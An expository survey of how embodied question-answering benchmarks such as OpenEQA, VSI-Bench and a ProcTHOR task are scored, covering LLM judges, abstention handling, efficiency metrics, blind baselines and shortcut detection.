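For OpenEQA, Majumdar and colleagues had a language model mark the answers. The judge receives the question, the stored answer and the agent's answer, plus the four extra accepted answers if the question is about an object's location. It returns a whole number σ from 1 (completely different) to 5 (a perfect match). The score, called LLM-Match, rescales the marks and averages them:

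C = (1/N) × Σ (σᵢ − 1) / 4 × 100%

In LLM-Match, a mark of 5 earns full credit, a 3 earns half and a 1 earns nothing. Four answers with marks of 5, 5, 3 and 1 give (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 62.5%. A score of 50% can mean that half the answers were perfect and half were useless, or that every answer was half right, so it isn't the share of questions an agent answered correctly.

The instructions to the judge include three worked examples. In one, the question is who is standing at the table, the stored answer is "woman", and the agent's answer of "Jessica" gets a 3. The judge never sees the room, so it can't check whether the woman is Jessica. For the same reason, an agent that correctly reports something the question's author overlooked will get a low mark.

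Majumdar and colleagues had two participants watch the tours and answer the questions. They scored 86.8% overall on this measure. They scored 98.7% on questions about the state of objects, where a short answer usually suffices, and 77.3% on questions about the location of objects, even though those questions have extra accepted answers. Some of the missing points probably come from differences in wording rather than mistakes about the room.

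To test GPT-4 as a judge, Majumdar and colleagues collected 100 answers each from a LLaMA-2 model that received no images, GPT-4V and people. Four raters scored the 300 answers without knowing their source. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4's was 0.909, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.91 to 0.93.

The mixture makes agreement easier, since almost any judge can tell a blind guess from a person's answer. On the 100 GPT-4V answers alone, the correlation was still 0.88. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 did much worse as judges of these answers, at 0.61 and 0.63. (The text of the supplement gives 0.66 and 0.68, but according to its table these are the two models' correlations with GPT-4, not with people.) Changes to the instructions made little difference. The marks correlated at 0.95 or more whether the prompt called the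 judge an "AI assistant" or a "professional evaluator", and whether a 5 meant a perfect match or an answer that contains the correct one.

A rank correlation does not show whether a judge is too generous. If people gave a set of answers marks from 1 to 4 and the judge gave each answer one mark more, the correlation would be 1, but LLM-Match would be 25 points too high. A designer who validates a new judge should therefore also compare its average mark with the human average.

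### When the judge changes

Majumdar and colleagues recommended using only GPT-4 as the judge, but a company can withdraw a model at any time. In *SplatReasoner*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a system that renders new views of a recorded room before answering. They used one version of GPT-4 to judge answers in the main experiments and another in the supplementary ones, because OpenAI had since deprecated the first. On a subset of 184 questions, the system scored 50.5% in the main experiments and 51.8% in the supplementary ones, apparently with the same settings. The new judge may explain the difference, but so may ordinary variation between runs.

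One paper's main comparison includes the human score and two older agents' scores from the 2024 OpenEQA paper, because the researchers could not rerun those agents without the code. A table like this can easily combine scores from different judges. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing every agent's answers along with its score, so that others can rescore the old answers with a new judge when the original is no longer available.

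Cai and colleagues tested how the choice of judge affects scores by using GPT-5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B to grade the same agents. Their own agent came first with all three judges, scoring 48.8%, 49.1% and 51.9% respectively. GraphEQA, an agent that stores what it has seen as a graph of rooms and objects, scored 19.8% with GPT-5 as the judge and 32.4% with LLaMA. It ranked below Ren and colleagues' agent with GPT-5 but scored nine points above it with LLaMA. This suggests that a large lead can survive a change of judge, but the order of the weaker agents may change.

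### Giving an abstaining agent a blind model's answer

LLM-Match gives no credit for "I can't tell from these images", so an agent that abstains would do better to guess. Majumdar and colleagues tried prompting their agents to guess, but this didn't work, so they added a rule. If a language model judges the agent's answer to be an abstention, the program replaces it with the answer of a blind model, the same language model the agent uses but without any information about the room.

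Some agents needed this rule constantly. Those that used GPT-4 to read descriptions of the room abstained on 36% to 55% of the questions in the episodic-memory form. The equivalent LLaMA-2 agents abstained on 3% to 12%, and GPT-4V, which saw the images directly, on 12%. The supplement gives the scores with and without the substituted guesses, in per cent:

| Agent | With substituted guesses | Without |
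|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with image captions | 43.6 | 29.3 |
| LLaMA-2 with image captions | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4 with ConceptGraphs | 36.5 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA-2 with ConceptGraphs | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 with Sparse Voxel Maps | 38.9 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-2 with Sparse Voxel Maps | 34.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4V | 49.5 | 46.7 |

(ConceptGraphs and Sparse Voxel Maps are two ways of turning a tour into a written list of objects and their positions.)

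With the substitution, GPT-4 beats LLaMA-2 in all three pairs, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that larger language models may be key to doing well on the task. Without it, LLaMA-2 wins all three by seven or eight points. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the substitution credits GPT-4 agents with guesses they declined to make, and without it they lose points for admitting that they lacked information.

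Of the 36.5% for GPT-4 with ConceptGraphs, 18.0 points came from the blind model's substituted answers. If this was the agent that abstained on 55% of the questions, those answers averaged 18.0 / 0.55 ≈ 33%, very close to blind GPT-4's score on the whole benchmark. On the 45% of questions that the agent did answer, it averaged 18.5 / 0.45 ≈ 41%. The published score doesn't show this combination of moderate performance and frequent abstention. In the active form of the benchmark, the same agent's score fell from 34.4% to 12.4% without the substitution.

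The substitution rule treats all agents alike, which is useful for measuring how much perception adds to guessing. But a designer who adopts it should also publish the abstention rate and the score without substitution alongside the main score.

Later systems have built the incentive to guess into their methods. In its last step, the system by Kim and colleagues compares an answer from recorded views with one that also draws on rendered views. The prompt for this step includes an instruction to reject answers that express uncertainty, such as "can't determine" or "maybe". The step raised LLM-Match from 54.5% to 57.8%. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 54.6%, so the new system's lead on the full set of questions depends entirely on this step. Some of the gain may come from new information in the rendered views and some from replacing abstentions with guesses, but the experiment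 doesn't separate the two.

### Questions without an answer

Abstaining is never the right response in OpenEQA or HM-EQA. The people who checked OpenEQA removed unanswerable questions, and Ren and colleagues told the model that wrote HM-EQA's questions to avoid options like "Can't determine". But an owner who misremembers the house will ask a robot about things that aren't there, and a test that only rewards answers encourages the robot to make something up.

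SEER-Bench, which Cai and colleagues used to test their coverage-based stopping rule, deliberately includes such questions. They make up 40% of the tasks and come in four types: the object is in a different room from the one named, it has a different colour or state, it isn't in the house, or the room doesn't exist. For the last two types, GPT-5 suggested objects and rooms rarely found in homes, such as a carriage or a sauna. An agent can reject those without looking, so Cai and colleagues also reused objects and rooms from other scenes in the dataset, which are plausible but absent.

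With GPT-5 as the judge, all four rival agents in the main experiment scored between 19.8% and 33.5%. An agent could score 40% by always answering "absent", if the judge accepts that answer. Cai and colleagues categorise a task as infeasible if the agent exceeds its step limit. If that counts as the agent's answer, an agent can also get credit on unanswerable questions by running out of steps.

A single score can't separate caution from ability, so a benchmark designer should report three figures: accuracy on the answerable questions, the share of unanswerable questions that the agent rejected, and the share of answerable questions that it wrongly rejected. An agent that rejects every question would get 0%, 100% and 100%.

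If a benchmark needs one number, it can subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ. An agent that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores zero. To maximize its expected score with λ = 1, an agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 3, if it is more than 75% sure. For a question with K options, λ = 1/(K − 1) gives a blind guess an expected score of zero, which has the same effect as the correction for guessing. A higher penalty suits questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as whether the stove is off.

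Cai and colleagues use a similar idea to score a whole series of tasks. They subtract 3 from each mark, so a wrong answer counts −2 and a perfect one +2. They then add up the results, divide by the maximum possible total and replace negative scores with zero. Three perfect answers and two wrong ones score (6 − 4) / 10 = 20%, compared with 60% under LLM-Match. Two perfect answers and three wrong ones score zero.

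This formula magnifies disagreements between judges. In series of ten tasks, the agent by Cai and colleagues had an LLM-Match of 49.0% with GPT-5 as the judge and 42.3% with Gemini, but its score for the whole series was 10.4% with GPT-5 and 1.3% with Gemini. If the judge gives an abstention on an answerable question a mark of 1, the formula scores it −2, the same as a false answer, so the penalty for errors doesn't make caution worthwhile.

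### Measuring efficiency

A robot that searches the whole house before every answer may be accurate but of little use. The standard measure for navigation is success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(hᵢ, lᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and hᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that succeeds after travelling 25 metres when the shortest path was 10 metres scores 0.4 for that episode.

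For active EQA, Majumdar and colleagues replaced success with the rescaled mark and distance with time steps:

E = (1/N) × Σ (σᵢ − 1)/4 × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ) × 100%

In this version, pᵢ is the number of steps the agent took and lᵢ is the number in the recorded tour, which is known to contain the answer. An answer with a mark of 3 after 120 steps, when the tour took 60, earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Using the tour avoids a problem with SPL, which requires the shortest path to a goal, because a question about an absent piano has no goal. Majumdar and colleagues remark that E could exceed 100% because the tour is not the shortest way to the answer, but the maximum in the denominator prevents this. An agent that finds the answer in half the steps of the tour therefore gets no more credit than one that takes as many steps as the tour.

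In the active form of OpenEQA, GPT-4V scored 41.8% for correctness and 7.5% for efficiency. Majumdar and colleagues expected low efficiency because the agent explored the building without regard to the question. Jiang and colleagues report a similar correctness score for their own agent, Fine-EQA, at 43.3%, but a higher efficiency of 29.2%. Their result covers all the active questions, while GPT-4V's covers only 184 of them. Jiang and colleagues also use distance rather than time steps in the formulas for their own benchmark. If they scored OpenEQA the same way, turning on the spot would not lower Fine-EQA's efficiency score.

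A more basic weakness of both measures is that they reward an agent for not exploring. An agent that answers without moving has pᵢ = 0, so the path factor is 1 and its efficiency equals its correctness. Majumdar and colleagues report no efficiency score for blind models, but by their formula blind GPT-4 would get 35.5%, more than either GPT-4V or Fine-EQA. An efficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without the correctness score. Ren and colleagues keep the two separate by plotting the success rate against the share of allowed steps, which shows how much accuracy the agent gains as it explores further.

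## Testing whether questions can be answered without looking

GPT-4 scored 35.5% on OpenEQA's active questions without receiving any images. GPT-4V, which received images, scored only six points higher. Much of a benchmark score can come from shortcuts, which are regularities that let a system answer correctly without the ability the question is supposed to test. A designer can find shortcuts before release by withholding parts of the input and measuring how much the score drops.

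### Four runs with missing input

| Run | What the system gets | What a high score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | nothing; it always gives the most common answer | uneven answers |
| Choices only | the answer choices | filler options, a favoured position in the list, or correct choices that look different from wrong ones |
| Question only (the blind baseline) | the question, and the choices if there are any | answers that follow from general knowledge, from the wording or from repeated questions |
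| Images only | the images, and the choices if there are any | images that give the answer away, such as a route that ends in front of the target |

*MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical questions with images, measured how accuracy changes when models see only parts of each item. Averaged over 13 configurations of open models, accuracy was 29.7% with the choices alone, 43.8% with images and choices, 54.0% with question and choices, and 62.6% with all three. Adding the question to the choices raised accuracy by 24 points, while then adding the images raised it by only about nine more.

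*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of questions about traffic videos, defines two differences that make such results easier to compare:

blind gap = blind accuracy − chance level

visual gain = accuracy with images − blind accuracy

If a model scores well above chance without visual input and improves little with it, that is a sign of shortcuts. If some answers are much more common than others, subtracting the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, instead of chance, from the model's score without visual input shows how much the question itself gives away.

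The visual gain is a net figure. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without images and 55 with them. It may have kept all 40 correct answers and gained 15, or lost 20 lucky guesses and gained 35. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the answers question by question, so a designer should save every answer given without images. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about single images, separately analyzes the questions each model missed without the image, which numbered from 317 to 498 depending on the model.

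The set-up also affects a blind score. The prompt should tell the model to guess instead of refusing. Majumdar and colleagues did this for OpenEQA with three worked examples, one of which picks "open" at random for a question about a door. If a model requires an image, it can be given a plain grey one. The blind and sighted runs should use the same model, or the measured gain from vision will include any difference between the two models.

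### Question-only models on EQA v1

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand and colleagues trained three programs on the questions and answers of EQA v1 without showing them a house. The first looks for the same question in the training set, or the one that shares the most words with it if there is no exact match, and gives that question's most common answer. The second is the question-reading network from PACMAN, the agent that Das and colleagues built for the benchmark. The third turns each word into a list of 100 numbers, averages the lists, and feeds the result to a simple classifier that picks one of 72 answers. Averaging discards word order, so the classifier receives only a rough representation of the question.

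The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with published results for PACMAN and for Neural Modular Control, a later agent from the same group. The columns give the agent's starting distance from the target. (The text of the paper has 20 steps for the middle distance, but the caption of its results table has 30.)

| System | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
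| PACMAN's question network alone | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Nearest training question | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Word averaging | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| PACMAN, trained by imitation | 48.5 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| PACMAN, then trained by trial and error | 50.2 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Neural Modular Control, trained by imitation | 43.1 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Neural Modular Control, then trained by trial and error | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |

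The word-averaging model beat every agent that started 30 or 50 steps away. Among agents that started ten steps away, only the best version of Neural Modular Control did better, answering about 30 more of the 933 test questions correctly.

Anand and colleagues found two causes. First, almost all the test questions and all but two of the validation questions also appear in the training set, so a program can memorise their usual answers. Second, those answers are right far too often, despite the entropy filter. Brown, grey and black account for about 59% of all stored answers. But always giving the most common answer scores only 17.2%, so most of the advantage comes from knowing the usual answer to each question.

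In one run, the word-averaging model got 53.3% of colour questions and 51.7% of location questions right, but only 9.1% of preposition questions. Preposition questions make up 2.4% of the training set, and their answers are more varied. If they are as rare in the test set, 9.1% is two correct answers out of 22. This is weak evidence that preposition questions require looking, because a text-only model trained on more examples might do much better.

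Anand and colleagues conclude that the agents of the time could not use what they saw and that seeing even hampered them, but images did help when the agent was in the right place. When the researchers led PACMAN's answering component along the shortest path, so that its last five images came from the right place, it scored 55.9%, ten points more than its question network alone. An agent that started 50 steps away often failed to get there, and its answering component then had to use images of something else. Even with perfect navigation, though, the best sighted model scored 56.5%, only about six points above word averaging.

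### What balancing achieved in IQUAD V1

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk ran the same kind of test on two benchmarks in *Shifting the Baseline*. They took the published answering model for each benchmark and replaced either the question or the visual input with zeros. So that poor exploration would not affect the results, they gave the models what a perfect explorer would have found: a map with the true position of every object for IQUAD V1, and the last five images on the shortest path for EQA v1. The table gives percentage accuracy in new rooms and houses.

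| Input | EQA v1 | IQUAD V1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority-answer baseline) | 19.8 | 41.7 |
| Question only | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Visual input only | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Both | 64.0 | 88.3 |

A model given only the question beats the majority-answer baseline by 29 points on EQA v1 but only matches it on IQUAD V1. Adding vision raises accuracy by 15 points on EQA v1 and 47 on IQUAD V1. IQUAD V1 places objects differently for the same question, so knowing the question alone gives no advantage. In EQA v1, one answer to a question is often about as common as all the others combined; for example, half of the bathtubs are grey.

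The 44.2% score for images alone reveals a shortcut that a run without images can't detect. The shortest path ends at the object the question is about, so a model that names the most striking colour or the kind of room in front of it is often right without being given the question. Thomason and colleagues recommend that researchers always report both a question-only and an images-only run, since many papers had done only one.

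They also found that the question had little influence on where the EQA v1 agent went. Starting 30 steps from the target, a version without the question stopped 4.11 metres away on average, compared with 4.17 for the full agent. Starting ten steps away, a version without the question or images, given only its previous action and which moves were possible, stopped 0.89 metres away, compared with 0.97 for the full agent.

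The 88.3% on IQUAD V1 helps to explain HIMN's poor counting. To reach that average, the answering model must have got about 65% of the counting questions right, even if it answered every existence and spatial question correctly. HIMN managed 48.4% on counting with perfect detection and navigation. This suggests that many of its errors came from what it had collected on its map, rather than from how it read the map.

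Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?*, object that only five of 128 questions in IQUAD V1 are equally likely to be true or false. Unbiased answers would produce about the same number by chance. If the 51,200 yes-or-no training questions divide evenly among 128 wordings, each wording occurs 400 times, and 400 coin tosses give exactly 200 heads about 4% of the time, which is about five wordings in 128. The question-only score of 41.7% is better evidence about bias, and it shows none that the model could use.

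The resulting test was narrow, with 30 kitchens, three question types and 70 words. The kitchens also differ from real ones, because the objects in the questions have to be missing half the time to make "yes" and "no" equally common. Most people who look for a fork in a real kitchen will find one.

Shelton and colleagues made a different trade-off in their own benchmark, PQB-EQA. Its questions come from people who played cooperative games together and are much more varied. One is whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest. But the environments are sections of the video game Minecraft, where it is easy to build a second place in which the same question has a different answer.

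Each question in PQB-EQA is asked in two environments with different correct answers, and those two answers are the choices both times. A blind model, which can't see the environment, gets exactly one of the two right if it always gives the same answer to the same question, so it scores 50% whatever it knows about the world. GPT-4o scored 50.7% blind and 82.7% with screenshots. The screenshots came from people who had already found the answer, so the higher score shows that the questions are answerable but not that GPT-4o could have explored the environment itself. People had to explore in all but three recordings, and they took 279 actions per question on average.

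### OpenEQA's first results

In the episodic-memory form of OpenEQA, Majumdar and colleagues measured 33.5% for blind GPT-4, 28.3% for blind LLaMA-2, 49.6% for GPT-4V and 86.8% for people. The supplement has the scores by category:

| Category | Blind GPT-4 | GPT-4V | Visual gain | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 15.4 | 43.4 | 28.0 | 87.9 |
| Attribute recognition | 31.5 | 57.2 | 25.7 | 87.9 |
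| Object location | 20.3 | 42.0 | 21.7 | 77.3 |
| World knowledge | 34.2 | 50.7 | 16.5 | 87.2 |
| Object state | 51.0 | 63.2 | 12.2 | 98.7 |
| Functional reasoning | 52.2 | 57.4 | 5.2 | 81.8 |
| Spatial understanding | 31.4 | 33.6 | 2.2 | 86.7 |
| All | 33.5 | 49.6 | 16.1 | 86.8 |

Images helped the models most on questions about what an object is or what it looks like. They hardly helped on spatial questions, and in Meta's announcement of the benchmark, Majumdar and colleagues called the models "nearly blind" on those. In their example, someone sitting on the living-room couch watching television asks which room is directly behind them. Even with images of the whole tour, the models picked a room more or less at random.

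Written descriptions of the scene didn't solve this. On spatial questions, GPT-4 scored 36.1% with image captions but only 29.1% with ConceptGraphs, even though ConceptGraphs lists positions. When Majumdar and colleagues deleted the positions and sizes from Sparse Voxel Maps, GPT-4's overall score went from 38.9% to 39.6%, so it evidently wasn't using the coordinates.

The size of the visual gain in each category is uncertain because GPT-4V answered only 500 of the 1,636 questions, or about 70 per category. The standard error for a single category is roughly five points, so the true gain on spatial questions could be zero or ten points. The spatial category is also broader than its name suggests, since its published examples include a question about whether the living-room table is clean.

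In the active form, where the agents had to collect their own images, GPT-4V's overall gain over blind GPT-4 shrank to six points. On functional reasoning, GPT-4V scored 45.6%, below blind GPT-4's 54.2%. Two of the three agents that used GPT-4 to read descriptions scored slightly below blind GPT-4 overall, even though the benchmark replaced their abstentions with blind guesses.

Agents have since scored well above the blind baseline. *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026) reports 35.9% for blind GPT-4o on the 184-question subset of the active form and 55.9% for a new agent that chooses where to explore. *HIMM* (2026) reports 65.6% for an agent based on GPT-4o, though GPT-4o also judged the answers. The blind score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the agents' lead over it grew from six points to between 20 and 30. The 2024 conclusion that seeing hardly helps no longer holds for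 the active questions as a whole, though these totals don't show how much the spatial category has improved.

### Whether a good guess is useful

When GPT-4 was asked the colour of a staircase railing without seeing any images, it answered "brown", which is often correct because many houses have brown railings. Majumdar and colleagues take such successes as a sign of how regular homes are. One could argue that a household robot ought to know these regularities, since without them it would have no reason to look for a saucepan in the kitchen before the bathroom. On this view, a benchmark that removes every regularity fails to reward useful knowledge.

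Shelton and colleagues reply with the example of a search-and-rescue robot. If a rescuer asks what is behind a concrete slab, the robot should not report what is often behind concrete slabs. *From Indoor to Open World* (2026) illustrates the same failure with a miniature room whose bed is 0.75 metres long. The model starts from the usual dimensions of furniture and gets the length wrong.

The reply also holds in an ordinary home. Suppose the stove is off 99 of every 100 times its owner asks about it. An agent that always answers "off" is right 99% of the time, but it tells the owner nothing new, because the owner already knows the stove is usually off and is asking in case it is on. The answer is useful only if the agent would have answered differently had the stove been on.

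A benchmark that counts steps can still reward knowledge of homes, since an agent that knows where to look first finishes sooner. A designer can report accuracy separately for the questions that a blind model got wrong. An agent that guesses "brown" for the color of a white railing gets no credit, so it has to look to do well on these questions.

### Training on the test set

A blind run with an untrained model shows what general knowledge is worth, but it can miss regularities that a model could only learn from the benchmark. Anand and colleagues found those by training on EQA v1's training split. Most recent benchmarks consist of test questions only, so Brown and colleagues propose that designers train a text-only model on the test set itself, using cross-validation to keep the answers to be predicted out of the training data:

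1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a small language model on the questions, choices and correct answers in four of the parts, without images.
3. Have it answer the fifth part. A multiple-choice question scores the probability that the model gives to the correct choice, and a numerical question earns partial credit for a close answer.
4. Repeat this until the model has answered each part once, starting afresh each time.
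5. Subtract the score that the same model had before any training.

Brown and colleagues ran the test on five benchmarks using Qwen2-7B, an open language model. The test takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
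| CV-Bench (spatial questions on single images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected for needing the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions from academic disciplines) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks that use templates, have the largest gains. A blind test without training would have missed the problem in VSI-Bench. The untrained model scored 25.5% on its multiple-choice questions, almost the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar. Training on some MMMU questions helps a model little with the others, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the image, presumably from what it had already learned.

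Some of the regularities are easy to see by tallying the answers, such as the many counts of "2" in VSI-Bench. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Some object sizes are also predictable. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of just over 3 cm, although radiators vary much more, averaging 146 cm with a standard deviation of 110 cm.

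To show how well a program can score using sizes alone, Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, on facts such as the average size of each kind of object. It scored 61.4% on object-size questions without using any video, while people who watched the videos scored 60.4% on a sample of these questions. The program had an advantage that no competitor gets, since it learned from the correct answers to other test questions. But a developer can give a model nearly the same advantage without using the test set, by generating training questions with the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it.

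### A pruned version of VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues then wrote filters for each question type to remove questions with predictable answers, such as those about objects close to the average size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 questions and left 2,362, which form VSI-Bench-Debiased. The table shows scores before and after filtering.

| Model | Original: video / blind | Visual gain | Pruned: video / blind | Visual gain |
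|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 / 46.9 | 19.2 | 58.3 / 32.3 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on similar questions | 57.1 / 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 / 32.0 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 / 32.5 | 11.1 | 41.5 / 28.2 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 / 27.0 | 9.0 | 29.6 / 21.2 | 8.5 |

Removing the questions that a blind model gets right will lower blind scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. As a control, Brown and colleagues removed the same number of questions at random. The visual gain stayed at 12.4 points for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B and 19.4 for Cambrian-S, so the choice of which questions to remove does matter. That choice had a large effect only for these two models, which started with the highest blind scores. An automatic procedure removed the most predictable questions in batches, recalculating after each batch. It raised the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's visual gain to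 between 14.1 and 14.7 points, a smaller increase than the handwritten filters produced.

One limit Brown and colleagues describe is that dividing the questions at random can put two questions about the same room in different parts, so some of the apparent patterns are specific to that room. Keeping each room's questions together lowered the language model's gain from 17.9 to 17.0 points and the random forest's overall score from 43.0% to 38.8%. The choice of program matters more than how the questions are divided. In one comparison, the language model and the random forest together selected 1,132 questions for removal but agreed on only 68, so there is no single correct pruned set.

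Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, although pruning can create new patterns for a model to exploit. For example, if the filters remove beds of average length, a model can learn to avoid guessing the average. A small gain on the stress test also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger model might learn more from the same text, and a text-only test can't detect shortcuts in the images. Brown and colleagues leave free-text answers to future work, so the method does not yet cover a benchmark like OpenEQA.

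### Blind scores of recent models

Whether blind scores rise as language models improve depends on the questions. Brown and colleagues found that larger language models did better blind on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench, where knowing more about the world doesn't help a model work out which way to turn in a particular room. In *HumanVQA*, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna scored 54.3% without the image and 88.4% with it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model of an earlier generation, scored 54.2% and 88.3%.

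Models do poorly on some new benchmarks when they can't see the images. In *Lost on Campus* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning and navigation, Qwen3.5-27B scored about the same as chance or the majority-answer baseline when given only the text, and substantially higher when also given images. On other benchmarks, blind models still beat chance. For example, one scored 45.4% on the ProcTHOR benchmark by Garg and colleagues, where chance is 33.0%.

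The results can also differ widely within one benchmark. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 points on some tasks and by almost nothing on others. On one multiple-choice task with five options in a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B answered every question correctly without an image, compared with 20% for random guessing.

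## Testing whether the agent gathered the evidence

In a pilot run of the ProcTHOR benchmark, Garg and colleagues had a vision-language model control a simulated robot, then asked it whether a toilet had been visible in the kitchen. The model correctly answered "no", although the robot had taken eight actions without leaving its starting point. In a second run, the simulator drove the robot along a 10.75-metre reference route, and the same model again answered "no" and earned the same credit.

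To answer from evidence, an agent has to bring the evidence into view, keep it until the question comes, and use it. Let r be the share of questions for which it sees the evidence, k the share of that evidence it keeps, u the share of the kept evidence it uses correctly, and g its success rate when it has to guess. Then

accuracy = rku + (1 − rku) × g

Suppose g, the accuracy without evidence, is 45%. An agent that sees the evidence for a fifth of the questions, and remembers and correctly uses all of it, scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 56%. An agent that sees the evidence for four fifths of the questions, but forgets half of it and misreads half of the rest, also scores 56%. A better search strategy would help the first agent much more than the second. To tell the two apart, a designer has to do part of the task for the agent, as Gordon and colleagues did with perfect detection and navigation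 in IQUAD V1.

### The ProcTHOR episodes

The robot must first find a target object and then answer questions about a reference route to it. The 200 test episodes form four groups of 50, with the longest routes passing through four or more rooms. The robot counts as having reached its target if it gets within 1.5 metres of that specific object and the object fills at least 0.5% of the camera image.

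A program writes the questions from the simulator's log of visible objects in up to six images sampled along the route. With each question, it stores the numbers of the images, or frames, that are supposed to support the answer. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* gives examples of all eight question families, paraphrased here:

| Family | Test questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
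| Existence | 113 | Which did the robot see in the bathroom: a desk lamp, plunger, statue or pencil? |
| Counting | 65 | How many different chairs did it see in the kitchen? |
| Whole-route count | 120 | How many different electronic objects did it see in the whole house? |
| Persistence | 131 | In how many rooms did it see a painting? |
| Room identification | 80 | In which room did it see a bed? |
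| Order | 73 | Did it see a sink before it saw a houseplant? |
| Presence change | 102 | Was a statue in view at some point but gone later? |
| Rooms visited | 116 | How many rooms did it enter? |

### The same questions with different evidence

Garg and colleagues kept the 800 test questions and their answer choices fixed and changed only what the model received. All the runs in this table used Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

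| Condition | What the model gets when it answers | Targets reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | the answer choices | none possible | 39.0% |
| Blind | the question, the choices and the name of the target's room | none possible | 45.4% |
| Closed loop | the question, the choices and a sample of images from its own exploration | 0 of 200 | 45.5% |
| Cited frames | the question, the choices and the stored frames for that question | none needed | 58.5% |
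| Replay | the same, with the frames taken while the simulator repeats the reference route | all 198 scored | 57.4% |

In the closed-loop run, the model chose each action from the current image and the name of the target, with no record of earlier steps. It took 12 actions per episode on average and moved the robot about one metre, while the reference routes average 6.6 metres in the shortest group and 22.9 metres in the longest. Every action had a valid format, so checking only for format errors would not have exposed the problem.

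Replay raised accuracy by 11.9 points, which means the reference route held useful evidence that the agent had not gathered. But replay also gives the model only the frames that matter for each question, whereas the closed-loop agent answers from evenly spaced images. Giving the model evenly spaced images from the reference route would separate the benefit of the route from the benefit of selecting frames.

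The results by family are less consistent. The chance levels come from *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, and all figures are percentages.

| Family | Chance | Blind | Closed loop | Cited frames | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 25.1 | 57.5 | 40.7 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| Counting | 28.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| Whole-route count | 28.6 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
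| Persistence | 30.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| Room identification | 28.2 | 65.0 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Order | 50.0 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Presence change | 50.0 | 36.3 | 61.8 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Rooms visited | 28.9 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 67.2 | 68.1 |

The blind and closed-loop runs had nearly identical totals, 363 and 364 correct answers, but this is partly a coincidence. The closed-loop agent got 42 more right across four families and 41 fewer across three others. Its images and different prompt evidently changed many answers, so the similar totals don't prove that the images had no effect. The agent barely moved, which is better evidence that it gathered little.

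The blind prompt also named the target's room, while the closed-loop prompt did not. This may have helped the blind model identify rooms, a task on which it led by 19 points. The label could also mislead the model, which sometimes mistook it for the robot's location and declined to answer questions about any other room. A fair comparison would include the label in both prompts or in neither.

The blind model did well on existence questions because it could guess many answers, for example that a bathroom has a plunger. The cited frames still added 16 points. They added 14 points on counting questions, but *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that always answering "2" scores 63.1% on these questions. None of the five conditions came close to that score, so chance level is a misleading baseline for counting questions.

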